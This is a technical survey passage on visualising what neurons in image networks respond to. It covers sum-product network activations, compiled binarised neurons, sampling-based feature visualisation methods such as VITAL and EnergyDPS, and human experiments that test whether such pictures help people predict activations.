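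The map mostly reflects nodes with small scopes. If every pixel in a pattern has a probability of 0.9 and the pixels are independent, a three-pixel node outputs 0.73 and a 100-pixel node outputs about 0.00003. The large node adds almost nothing to the average, however well it matches the image. Another map in the preprint avoids this problem by dividing the image into equal patches and calculating the probability of each patch under the whole network, with all other pixels summed out. The method also works for regions that match no node's scope. The outlines have low probability in this map too.

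### Classifying images from the activations

Vergari and colleagues next tested whether the activations were useful for classification. They passed each image through an SPN, recorded the logarithm of the activation of every sum and product node, and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's label from these numbers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw pixels and on the activations of the hidden neurons in three restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which had 500, 1,000 and 5,000 such neurons. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, with results for the best of the three SPNs and the best of the three RBMs on each dataset.

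| Dataset | Raw pixels | Best RBM | Best SPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 69.3 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| Convex | 53.5 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Letters | 75.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Silhouettes | 62.7 | 68.9 | 66.6 |
| Digits | 90.6 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

The SPNs beat the RBMs by 5.5 percentage points on convex shapes and by less than 1.5 points on rectangles, letters and digits, but did worse on silhouettes. Some of the SPNs gave the classifier many more numbers than the RBMs did, but more numbers did not always lead to higher accuracy. On rectangles, 537 nodes with medium scopes reached 98.5 per cent accuracy. On digits, the 21,992 nodes with small scopes reached 96.0 per cent, while the 1,397 with large scopes reached 97.4 per cent.

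These results do not show that the pictures are faithful, because the classifier uses the activations that real images produce, not the pictures. This is clearest in the rectangle networks, whose pictures were hard to interpret but whose activations still let the classifier label nearly 98 per cent of the test images correctly. Two nodes can also have the same picture but respond differently to other inputs, as components B and C did in the previous section.

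An experiment in the preprint comes closer to testing the scopes. Vergari and colleagues replaced the node activations with 1,000 other numbers, each the probability of a randomly chosen rectangular patch under the whole SPN. The classifier was less accurate with the random patches in almost all cases, and adding another 1,000 patches made almost no difference for letters and digits. The learned nodes therefore capture something that random patches miss. But a node differs from a patch in two ways, because its scope is learned and it describes only some of the images. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences. The most heavily restricted SPNs also did far better with patches than the other comparisons would suggest.

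Running every training image through the node can catch some wrong pictures. If any image activates the node more than the picture does, the max-product search has missed the node's most likely input.

### Turning activations back into inputs

It should be possible to reconstruct an input from its activations if they retain enough information about it. Vergari, Peharz and colleagues (2017), in *Encoding and Decoding Representations with Sum- and Max-Product Networks*, do this with the max-product version of an SPN, without training the network to reconstruct inputs. They store the activations that an input produces, then use them to retrace the winning branches from the top. At each leaf they choose the value whose probability is closest to the stored activation. If a leaf gives "on" a probability of 0.9 and "off" a probability of 0.1, the stored activation identifies the pixel's value exactly.

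In *Sum-Product Autoencoding*, Vergari, Peharz and colleagues compare two shorter codes that omit the leaves. One stores the activations of the max and product nodes, and the other stores only which child each max node on the path selected. They prove that both codes give the same reconstruction, because both determine the same path through the network. The reconstruction uses each leaf's most likely value, which may differ from the original.

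On ten datasets of texts, images, music and biological data, this procedure exactly reproduced 16 per cent of the test inputs and 67 per cent of the lists of labels that came with them. When a linear model predicted the code for a list of labels and half of the code was then deleted at random, the share of lists reproduced exactly fell by less than half on average.

Displaying images that share a code is another way to see what an SPN has learned. In a digit network, images with the same code could show different digits but had similar slants or strokes. Such a set of images describes a path through many nodes rather than any single node. *Sum-Product Autoencoding* also extends the pictures of single nodes to text. It shows a node in a network trained on research papers as a cloud of the words in the node's scope, and a product node combines its children's clouds into a broader topic.

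### Neurons in an ordinary network

The main objection to these pictures is that they explain only the SPN's own nodes. Even if someone trains an SPN and a classifier on the same photographs, nothing ensures that the SPN's nodes correspond to the classifier's neurons, so a faithful picture of a node is not evidence about a neuron. To apply tractable models to an existing neuron, one can rewrite the neuron as a circuit, average its output over a tractable model of the inputs, or train a circuit to imitate it.

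### Compiling a binarised neuron

One can rewrite a binarised neuron as a binary decision diagram (BDD), because its inputs and output each have only two values. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) defines the neuron's output as 1 if its weighted sum plus bias is at least zero, and −1 otherwise. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which applies BDDs to whole binarised networks, describes a graph in which every node tests one input and has one exit for each of that input's two values. The exits eventually lead to an endpoint marked with the output. An ordered BDD tests the inputs in the same order on every route.

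For example, a neuron might have inputs of 0 or 1, weights of 2, 1 and 1, and fire when its weighted sum is at least 2. Its diagram has three tests. If the first input is on, the neuron fires. If it is off, the neuron fires only when the second and third inputs are both on.

Suppose the inputs are independent and are on with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6. With the first input off, the neuron fires with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Overall, it fires with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.478. The most likely firing input is (0,1,1), which has a probability of 0.378 and accounts for 79 per cent of firings. The strongest input is (1,1,1), with a sum of 4 and a probability of 0.042.

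These answers are exact because every complete input follows a single route through the diagram. That makes the diagram selective, so the max-product search finds the most likely firing input without error. If the model of the inputs is a mixture of several independent distributions, one can still calculate the firing probability exactly by running the diagram once for each distribution and averaging the results. But finding the most likely firing input becomes hard again, because several components can contribute to the same input.

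The diagram also has to be small enough to build. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that compiles one neuron in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that the time depends on the size of the weights as well as the number of inputs. Once the diagram has tested some of the inputs, only their weighted total affects the rest of the calculation, so routes with the same total can merge. If a neuron has 784 inputs of 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1, there are at most i + 1 different totals after i inputs, so the diagram needs at most 307,720 tests. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the number of totals doubles with each input, and merging equal totals no longer guarantees a small diagram.

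Deeper neurons are harder because they depend on many totals. Tracking ten first-layer neurons over 784 pixels could involve up to 785¹⁰, or about 10²⁹, combinations of totals. Shi and colleagues also compile networks into sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on conditions that involve several inputs. They found that compact diagrams of this kind were feasible to obtain, and include a case study on handwritten digits.

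The result is exact for the binarised network, but if the network began with real-valued activations, the diagram describes a simplified version of it. Shi and colleagues used their diagrams to study robustness, the extent to which a network's answer stays the same when the input changes. In the digit study, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness. High accuracy on test images therefore does not show how a network responds to other inputs, but the compiled diagram can be used to calculate this.

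### Averaging over likely inputs

We can also leave the neuron unchanged and use a tractable model of its inputs. The aim is then to calculate the neuron's expected output, which is its average activation over inputs weighted by their probability under the model. Peharz lists expectations among the quantities that suitable probabilistic circuits can calculate exactly in polynomial time.

Any SPN can give the exact average of a first-layer neuron's weighted sum, w·x + b, because this average is the same sum applied to the average value of each input, which the SPN gives exactly. But applying the activation function to that result doesn't generally give the neuron's average output. In the two-variable SPN of the previous section, X and Y each have an average of 0.49, so the average of X + Y − 1 is −0.02, and applying a ReLU to this gives 0. The neuron ReLU(X + Y − 1), however, outputs 1 at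 (1,1), which has a probability of 0.412, and 0 everywhere else, so its expected output is 0.412.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, note that calculating the expected output exactly is intractable even for logistic regression with naive Bayes as the input model. They give an exact method for regression models that are themselves circuits and have a structure compatible with the input model's. For classification, they use an approximation, which they tested on small images of digits and clothing. An ordinary deep network does not have the structure their exact method needs.

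For a deep neuron, sampling is the practical alternative. An SPN generates independent images directly, without the long chain of updates that the deep belief net needed in 2009. One can pass these images through any network and average the neuron's activations. With 10,000 images, the standard error of an estimated firing rate is at most half a percentage point. The remaining error comes from the SPN, whose images may not resemble the network's usual inputs. The samples Vergari and colleagues drew from their own SPNs were visibly noisy.

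Calculating a neuron's average output separately for each pixel gives a picture. In the two-variable example, the expected output is 0.84 when X is on and 0 when X is off, so a map of the inputs would mark X as important. If a neuron either fires or doesn't, this map shows how often it fires when each pixel is on. Bayes' rule converts this into how often each pixel is on when the neuron fires. Neither map shows which pixels have to be on together.

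### Training a circuit to imitate the neuron

A circuit trained to imitate an existing neuron is called a surrogate. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the features, and as Peharz explains, this is not enough to predict some features from others. That requires a joint model. To build such a model for a neuron, one could run the original network on many images, record whether the neuron fires on each, and train an SPN on the pixels and this result together. The SPN would then give the probability of any pixel or patch given that the neuron fires.

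These probabilities would be exact for the surrogate but approximate for the neuron. The surrogate could agree with the neuron on most images and still be useless. If the neuron fires on 1 per cent of images, a surrogate that never predicts firing is right 99 per cent of the time. The learning algorithm could easily produce a surrogate close to this, because it clusters images by their main differences, and the neuron's output is only one column among hundreds.

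Training an SPN only on the images that make the neuron fire would remove that problem but leave much less data. If a neuron fires on fewer than 1 per cent of the 50,000 training digits, fewer than 500 images remain. With the setting that Vergari and colleagues used for their smallest networks, training would not split a set this small. The picture would then show each pixel's more common value, which is a poor summary if the neuron responds to several different shapes.

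A surrogate's picture is at least easy to check by feeding it to the original neuron. If the neuron does not fire, the picture is wrong. If it fires, the picture is an activating input, but whether it is the most likely one still depends on the surrogate and the search.

The SPNs in Vergari and colleagues' experiments modelled images of 784 binary pixels, and those in Geh's modelled images of 10,000 greyscale pixels. A surrogate for the classifier in the earlier bell pepper example would have to model 154,587 colour values. Fitting an accurate surrogate to a particular neuron is a further task beyond modelling images.

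### Probabilistic circuits by 2026

The largest digit network in the 2016 study had about 199,000 connections, whereas the recent circuits that Suresh and colleagues mention have hundreds of millions of parameters. Larger circuits can model images better, which would help with averaging and surrogates. But size alone does not make the most likely input easier to find or the neurons of an existing network easier to compile.

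In 2026, Peharz describes the researchers in this area as a small but growing community. His thesis draws together a decade of research on probabilistic circuits. Its headings include integration with deep learning, combinations with intractable models, and links to symbolic methods, but not the visualisation of neurons. The pictures that followed the 2016 preprint, in Geh's study and in the work on decoding, still show the nodes of SPNs. Shi and colleagues compiled ordinary binarised neurons, but for a different purpose.

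## From one image to a distribution of images, from 2017

Even an exact solver for the most likely input returns a single image, and a neuron may respond almost as strongly to many others. Complex cells in the visual cortex, for example, respond to stripes of a certain width and angle wherever the bright bars fall, whereas simple cells respond to the same stripes only if the bars fall in the right place.

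Cadena, Weis and colleagues, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), simulated a simple cell and a complex cell. The complex cell's response stayed above 80 per cent of its maximum wherever the stripes were positioned, but one position produced a slightly stronger response than the rest. Activation maximisation finds that position and returns a single patch of stripes, as it does for the simple cell, so a viewer could not tell the two cells apart. Repeating the search from random starts didn't help much, since four of six runs ended at the same patch. Finding the most likely input would not help either, because it is also a single patch.

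A set of images can show this variety. Researchers can produce one by sampling, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009 by clamping a neuron, or by searching for several different images at once.

### Adding noise to the search

In 2017, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, turned activation maximisation into a sampling method. Each update adds three terms to the current image x:

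x ← x + ε₁ × (gradient of log p(x)) + ε₂ × (gradient of log p(active | x)) + noise

The first term moves the image towards images that are likely in general, and the second towards images that activate the neuron more. The noise has standard deviation ε₃ and stops the image from settling in one place. By Bayes' rule, the two log probabilities add up to log p(x | active) plus a constant. If ε₁ and ε₂ are equal and small, and the variance of the noise is twice their value, the chain samples approximately from p(x | active).

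A one-pixel example shows what the noise does. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, so the gradient of log p(x) is −x, and suppose the gradient of log p(active | x) is 2 over the relevant range. Without noise, the updates stop at x = 2, where the two gradients cancel. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.14, the pixel keeps moving and spends about 95 per cent of its time between 0 and 4, which is the correct spread. Its variance is 0.5 per cent too large because the steps are not infinitely small. The full version of this algorithm corrects the error by rejecting some steps, but Nguyen and colleagues omit this correction.

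The first term requires the gradient of log p(x), which they estimate with a denoising autoencoder. The change the autoencoder makes to an image, divided by the variance of the noise it was trained to remove, approximates this gradient. The approximation becomes exact as that variance shrinks, provided the network is large enough and trained for long enough. For the single pixel, the best possible denoiser for noise of standard deviation 0.1 gives −0.99x, while the exact gradient is −x.

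Updating the pixels directly worked badly because the autoencoder modelled photographs poorly and the chain moved slowly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore updated the codes of a generator network, as in their 2016 method. That method tended to produce the same composition from every starting point, and the results resembled the training photographs that activated the neuron most. Adding a learned prior over codes made the pictures much more varied. For a hidden neuron that earlier work had identified as a face detector, the pictures included human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble a face, such as the windows of a house.

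However, the share of dog faces among these pictures does not measure how often dogs activate the neuron in practice. The best-looking images came from ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷, and larger amounts of noise often made the images worse. Noise this small cannot move a code from one kind of image to another, so the variety must come mostly from the starting codes and the path the updates take.

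### Images that differ as much as possible

Cadena and colleagues made variety part of the objective. They search for several images x₁, x₂, … at once and maximise

Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log p(xᵢ) + γ × (smallest distance between any two of the images)

Here a is the activation, and the distance is between the activations that two images produce in the previous layer. The prior p(x) comes from PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones and can therefore calculate the probability of a whole patch. Cadena and colleagues chose α by eye.

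They use the smallest distance because a large average can hide duplicates. Suppose six patches of stripes differ only in position, measured as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. If three patches share one position and three share the opposite one, the average distance between pairs is 108 degrees, the same as for six evenly spaced patches. But the smallest distance is 0 degrees in the first case and 60 degrees in the second.

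For each neuron, they chose the largest γ that kept the average activation above 90 per cent of the maximum. In one convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG-19, this made the smallest distance between images 2 to 100 times as large as with random starts alone. Neurons in a network of the same design with random weights tolerated much less variety, so VGG-19 learned this tolerance.

Some VGG-19 neurons responded to a texture, such as a dark grid, wherever its lines fell. Others responded only to a shape in a particular place, such as a circle in the lower half of the patch, but did so even if its colour varied or it was slightly deformed. ResNet-50, another classifier with comparable accuracy, had almost no texture neurons in its early layers. Conventional activation maximisation would not have revealed this difference.

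The images show how far an input can change while the activation stays high, but not which of these inputs are common, because the search pushes the images apart. The 90 per cent threshold also excludes inputs that activate the neuron only moderately.

### Matching the features of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image whose activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For an output neuron, the reference images are random photographs of its class. For a hidden neuron, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

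The distribution in question describes how activations vary across the positions within an image. Suppose a channel (the map of activations from one set of sliding weights) has four positions, and a real image gives 6, 0, 1 and 0. A picture full of repeated patterns might give 5, 4, 5 and 4. VITAL sorts both lists, pairs the largest value with the largest, the second with the second and so on, and averages the squared differences:

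((5 − 6)² + (5 − 1)² + (4 − 0)² + (4 − 0)²) / 4 = 12.25

An image that gives 0, 6, 0 and 1 has a loss of zero, because the order doesn't matter. Repetition therefore raises the loss unless the real images are repetitive too. With several reference images, VITAL averages their sorted lists, so its target is one typical image rather than the variety among them.

For hidden neurons, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron under study. For a neuron that detects beaks, photographs of birds on grass also activate the channels for grass, but these have little relevance to the neuron, so the weighting mostly removes them. VITAL therefore addresses the problem of the lawn mower's grass by using relevance within the network itself, rather than a generator, to select which details to keep.

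On networks trained on ImageNet, Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with three other methods: a search over frequencies; MACO, which fixes the frequency magnitudes; and DeepInversion, which optimises the class score and uses statistics of the network's features. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Method | Correct class according to ResNet-50 (%) | FID | Correct class according to CLIP (%) |
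|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency search | 21.3 | 422 | 6.7 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 361 | 12.9 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 36 | 29.9 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 59 | 66.6 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1 |

FID measures the distance between the features of the pictures and those of real photographs, so a lower score is better. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text. VITAL also worked on vision transformers, which DeepInversion does not support. For one of these transformers, CLIP classified 56 per cent of VITAL's pictures correctly, compared with 18 per cent of MACO's.

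In a study, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures higher than the alternatives. They judged how well pictures of output neurons fitted the class name, and how well pictures of hidden neurons matched the patches that activate them most. They also described some pictures without a hint, and their descriptions were closer to the true class for VITAL's pictures than for the others.

These results show that the pictures are recognisable, but they don't establish that the pictures accurately show what a neuron responds to. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the FID comparison favours a method that copies the features of real images. Asking people to compare pictures with the patches a neuron prefers also favours such a method. For output neurons, the basic method uses class labels to select the photographs and takes the features from earlier layers, so it does not use the neuron's own weights.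 If the lawn mower neuron responded only to a handle, this version could still produce a picture of the whole machine on a lawn. Relevance scores make the result depend on the neuron, so the hidden-neuron pictures are better evidence in this respect.

### Inputs with a chosen output

The methods so far concentrate on high activations. Bayes-TrEx (Booth et al., 2021) samples inputs for which a classifier gives whatever output the user chooses, such as equal probabilities for two classes. It multiplies the prior by a bell curve centred on the chosen output, then samples from the result with a Markov chain.

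The same idea works for a neuron's activation. Suppose only three images are possible, with prior probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 1 and 3. To favour activations near 1, we can multiply each probability by a bell curve centred on 1 with standard deviation 0.5, then rescale. The first image now has a probability of 0.25, the second has 0.75, and the third has almost none. Halving the standard deviation gives the second image 99.9 per cent. A narrower curve keeps activations closer to the target, but with real images it makes sampling harder, because most changes to an image would move its activation too far from the target.

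### The closest distribution with a required average activation

Instead of choosing an activation for every image, one can require the images to reach a certain activation on average. Many distributions would satisfy this, and Zhou and colleagues propose choosing the one closest to the distribution of natural images, p(x). They call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

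KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x))

The task is to find the distribution q that minimises this sum, given that its probabilities add up to 1 and its average activation is m. The method of Lagrange multipliers introduces one unknown for each condition, here μ and λ, and sets the derivative for each image to zero:

log(q(x)/p(x)) + 1 − λa(x) − μ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives

q(x) = p(x) exp(λa(x)) / Z

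where Z is the total of p(x) exp(λa(x)) over all images. To check that this is the minimum, call the solution q* and take any other distribution q with the same average activation. Substituting the formula for q* gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) + λm − log Z

The last two terms are the same for every such q, and the first is zero only if q equals q*.

Zhou and colleagues obtain the same formula, writing β for λ. They require the average activation under q to be at least m. If natural images already meet this requirement, λ is zero and q is the prior. Otherwise only one value of λ gives an average of m. The derivative of the average with respect to λ is the variance of the activation under q, so the average never falls as λ rises, and one can find λ by bisection.

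Setting λ = 1 multiplies the prior probabilities of the three images by e⁰ = 1, e¹ = 2.72 and e³ = 20.1. The results are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing each by their total, 1.69, gives the second row of the table.

| λ | Image with activation 0 | Image with activation 1 | Image with activation 3 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
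| 2 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 2.84 |

At λ = 0, the most probable image is the typical input, whether or not it activates the neuron. The second image becomes the most probable at λ = 0.88, and the third overtakes it at λ = 1.68. As λ grows further, all the probability moves to the input that activates the neuron most strongly, so activation maximisation is one end of a continuous scale. Even at λ = 1, the most probable image accounts for less than half of the distribution, so showing only that image leaves out most of it.

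If a(x) is the logarithm of p(active | x), then λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and q is exactly p(x | active). For a raw activation, no value of λ is special in this way. Choosing m instead of λ at least removes the arbitrary scale of the activation, because doubling both the activations and m leaves q unchanged.

### An average or a threshold

A simpler way to define the activating images is to set a threshold, discard every image whose activation is below it, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. A gallery of the photographs that activate a neuron most is a rough version of this. Zhou and colleagues object that such a gallery tends to contain images that barely pass the threshold, and that a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

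The three images show the second problem in an extreme form. With a threshold just below 1, the second image has a probability of 0.97 and the third has 0.03. With a threshold just above 1, only the third remains. The probabilities change smoothly if we vary λ instead.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that a threshold never gets closer to natural images than their principle does at the same average activation. This follows from the definition, because their principle selects the closest of all distributions with that average, including the threshold's. The lower threshold gives an average of 1.07 and a KL divergence of 1.20 from the prior, while the closest distribution with that average has a divergence of 0.57. In a test with points in a plane, they found the same ordering with a different measure of distance, which was 0.62 for the threshold and 0.51 for their principle at the highest activation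 they tried.

But getting closer to natural images can mean including images that don't activate the neuron at all. In the example, the closest distribution with an average activation of 1.07 gives one such image, the first, a probability of 0.33. The threshold shows exactly which inputs are likely when the activation exceeds a certain level, whereas the soft constraint shows how little the distribution of natural images has to change to raise the average activation.

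### Sampling with a diffusion model

The calculation takes a few multiplications for three images, but nobody can list all possible photographs or calculate Z for them. Zhou and colleagues therefore sample from q with a diffusion model that has learned to generate natural images. Unlike DiffExplainer and DEXTER, their method, EnergyDPS, steers the image directly, without a prompt.

1. Start with an image of pure noise.
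2. Use the diffusion model to predict the clean image that the current noisy image will lead to.
3. Calculate the activation for the predicted image, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
4. Take the model's usual step towards a less noisy image, and add the gradient multiplied by λ and a step size.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the noise is gone.

Different starting noise gives different images. The method needs no extra training for each neuron, only a gradient.

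This procedure is approximate. The diffusion model only approximates the distribution of natural images, and it removes noise in a finite number of steps. The correction in step 4 is also inexact. Zhou and colleagues prove that the exact correction would produce samples from q, but it depends on what q becomes after noise is added, which is unknown. Calculating this correction would require averaging exp(λa(x)) over all the clean images that the noisy one could lead to. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of one predicted image.

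The earlier two-pixel neuron, which responds whenever its inputs differ, shows how EnergyDPS can make the wrong correction. Suppose a noisy image could lead only to (0.71, −0.71) or (−0.71, 0.71). Both images activate the neuron equally, so the right correction is zero. But the predicted image is a blend of the two and activates the neuron less, so EnergyDPS pushes the prediction towards whichever image is already more likely.

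A tractable model would avoid this in simple cases. If p(x) is a sum-product network and the activation is a weighted sum of pixels, exp(λa(x)) splits into one factor per pixel, and each factor can go into that pixel's leaves. After rescaling, the result is another sum-product network, and a single pass gives Z exactly. For the two-variable network with components A, B and C, the activation X + Y and λ = 1 give Z = 3.90 and raise the probability of (1,1) from 0.41 to 0.78. For a deep neuron, exp(λa(x)) does not split into one factor per pixel, so a tractable prior alone would not be enough.

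In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also turned the steering off whenever the activation exceeded a preset cap, to stop extreme activations from dominating. The cap is sensible in practice, but the formula for q doesn't include it, so the samples come from a somewhat different distribution. They also tuned each method until its activations were comparable to those of the top four ImageNet photographs, rather than solving for λ exactly.

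### Testing EnergyDPS on DINOv3

The main test used features of DINOv3 rather than its individual neurons, because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things. To get these features, Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on a million ImageNet images. It represents a layer's activations at each position as a combination of 64 features from a large dictionary, each with its own activation.

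The table adds EnergyDPS to their comparison of MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 features. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality, and higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 |

EnergyDPS was clearly ahead on QualiCLIP but almost level with DiffExplainer on NRQM. The comparison did not include DEXTER, which reached an activation of only 1.4 on one feature that Zhou and colleagues tried, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

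Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what each set had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score. The four people's individual scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. The paper's summary gives 2.92, 1.92 and 1.95, which does not match those scores and puts DiffExplainer above MACO. The people differed widely. One rated MACO at 2.77, only slightly below EnergyDPS at 2.90, while another gave MACO 1.02 and EnergyDPS 3.57.

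The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods, but no rater had to predict which new images would activate the feature. The evidence that the images are faithful is that they reach similar activations, as MACO's and DiffExplainer's also did. Zhou and colleagues caution that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

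In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues added a second score to steer the images, which measured how well an image matched a fixed piece of text. Across four images, this score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed considerably, while the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into an explanation. It also shows that quite different images can activate the same feature about equally.

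Zhou and colleagues also tried the methods on individual neurons. For one neuron, the four photographs with the highest activations showed dissimilar things, and the pictures from MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS varied drastically and often looked like plain texture. They suggest that the neuron combines several unrelated features. If so, accurate samples from q should show those features in separate images, in proportion to their probabilities. The texture-like samples could mean that texture drives the neuron, or that the approximate sampler failed to find the separate kinds of image.

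## Tests of whether an explanation predicts the neuron, from 2021

A picture meant to show what a neuron responds to should help people predict which new images will activate it. The raters who preferred the pictures from VITAL and EnergyDPS never had to make such predictions. Researchers based mainly in Tübingen had already given people this task in three experiments, using synthetic pictures from the 2017 search method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They compared these pictures with the simplest alternative, a few photographs that strongly activate the neuron.

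### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020; appeared at a conference in 2021) reports two laboratory experiments, one with 10 people and one with 23. The network was Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each "neuron" was a whole activation map, averaged over its positions.

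Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the neuron and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. One came from the top of the neuron's activation range and the other from the bottom, so the task was as easy as possible. Guessing would be right half the time, and people who saw no reference images did little better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

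| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82 | 92 |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72 | 91 |
| One strongest only, second experiment | 64 | 73 |

The synthetic pictures clearly helped, but photographs helped more in every row. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing neurons that Olah and colleagues had singled out as easy to interpret.

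One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a neuron behaves on natural inputs. That is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but it doesn't establish whether people had learned what causes the activation.

Suppose the lawn mower neuron responds only to the handle, but a participant concludes from the reference photographs that it responds to grass. If grass appears in 95 per cent of the photographs that activate the neuron most and 5 per cent of those that activate it least, the participant will still be right 95 per cent of the time if they guess whenever both photographs or neither contain grass.

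### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic pictures expected them to be better at showing what makes a neuron respond, because they leave out details that merely accompany the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 crowd workers and two of the paper's authors.

They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron in the same network and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a uniform colour. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy, and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who believed that the lawn mower neuron responds to grass would tend to wrongly choose the copy with the handle covered.

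Each crowd worker saw one kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Synthetic pictures | 67 |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67 |

Synthetic pictures raised accuracy by about seven points over no pictures, and every other kind of picture tested helped about as much. The two authors, who knew the task thoroughly, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. Simple rules that ignore the neuron were nearly as accurate. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63 per cent of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose covered area had contained the least variation.

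Covering a patch is an intervention, and in the heartbeat example the filter, not the pattern, predicted the effect of an intervention. This task should therefore have favoured a search that returns something close to the filter. The 2017 method may have lost that advantage because it includes smoothing, which moves the picture towards the pattern. The task is also imprecise because, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, a square of fixed size cannot cover exactly the part of the image that matters. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation, so some of the failures may come from pairs with nearly equal activations.

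### Larger models and less extreme images

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the task of choosing between two photographs to 767 neurons in nine models. The smallest model was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Two had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

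People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model when they had photographs as references, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs in every model tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures on the vision transformers, because the available method worked only with a step they could not justify. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples gave better synthetic pictures than the ordinary version, but they were still far less helpful than photographs.

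The synthetic pictures failed even though the researchers had adjusted the search for each neuron so that its pictures activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset did. High activation is therefore poor evidence that a picture will help anyone predict the neuron's responses. With photographs, people's confident answers were more often correct than their less confident ones for almost all the models, but with synthetic pictures this was true of two models at most.

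The most important result came when the researchers made the test slightly harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but drew the test photographs from less extreme parts of the neuron's activation range, so a strong test image might now be at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. What people had learned from the references helped them little below the very top of the range.

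Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could build automatic substitutes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), one such attempt, repeats the 2023 experiment with a measure of image similarity in place of people. It uses photographs as reference images because synthetic images had helped people less when choosing between two photographs.

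Those experiments all used the 2017 method or an extension of it, so the later methods MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS could do better. Their pictures look more natural, which might help people match them with photographs, but they might also contain more details like the lawn mower's grass.

### Faithful pictures that people cannot read

A participant's score depends on both the picture and their ability to interpret it. For example, if a first-layer neuron's weights are a random scatter of 1 and −1, its strongest input is an exact copy of those weights, which is as faithful as a picture can be. A computer could use this picture to rank any two photographs perfectly by the neuron's response, multiplying each photograph with the picture pixel by pixel and adding up the results, but a person would see speckle and have to guess.

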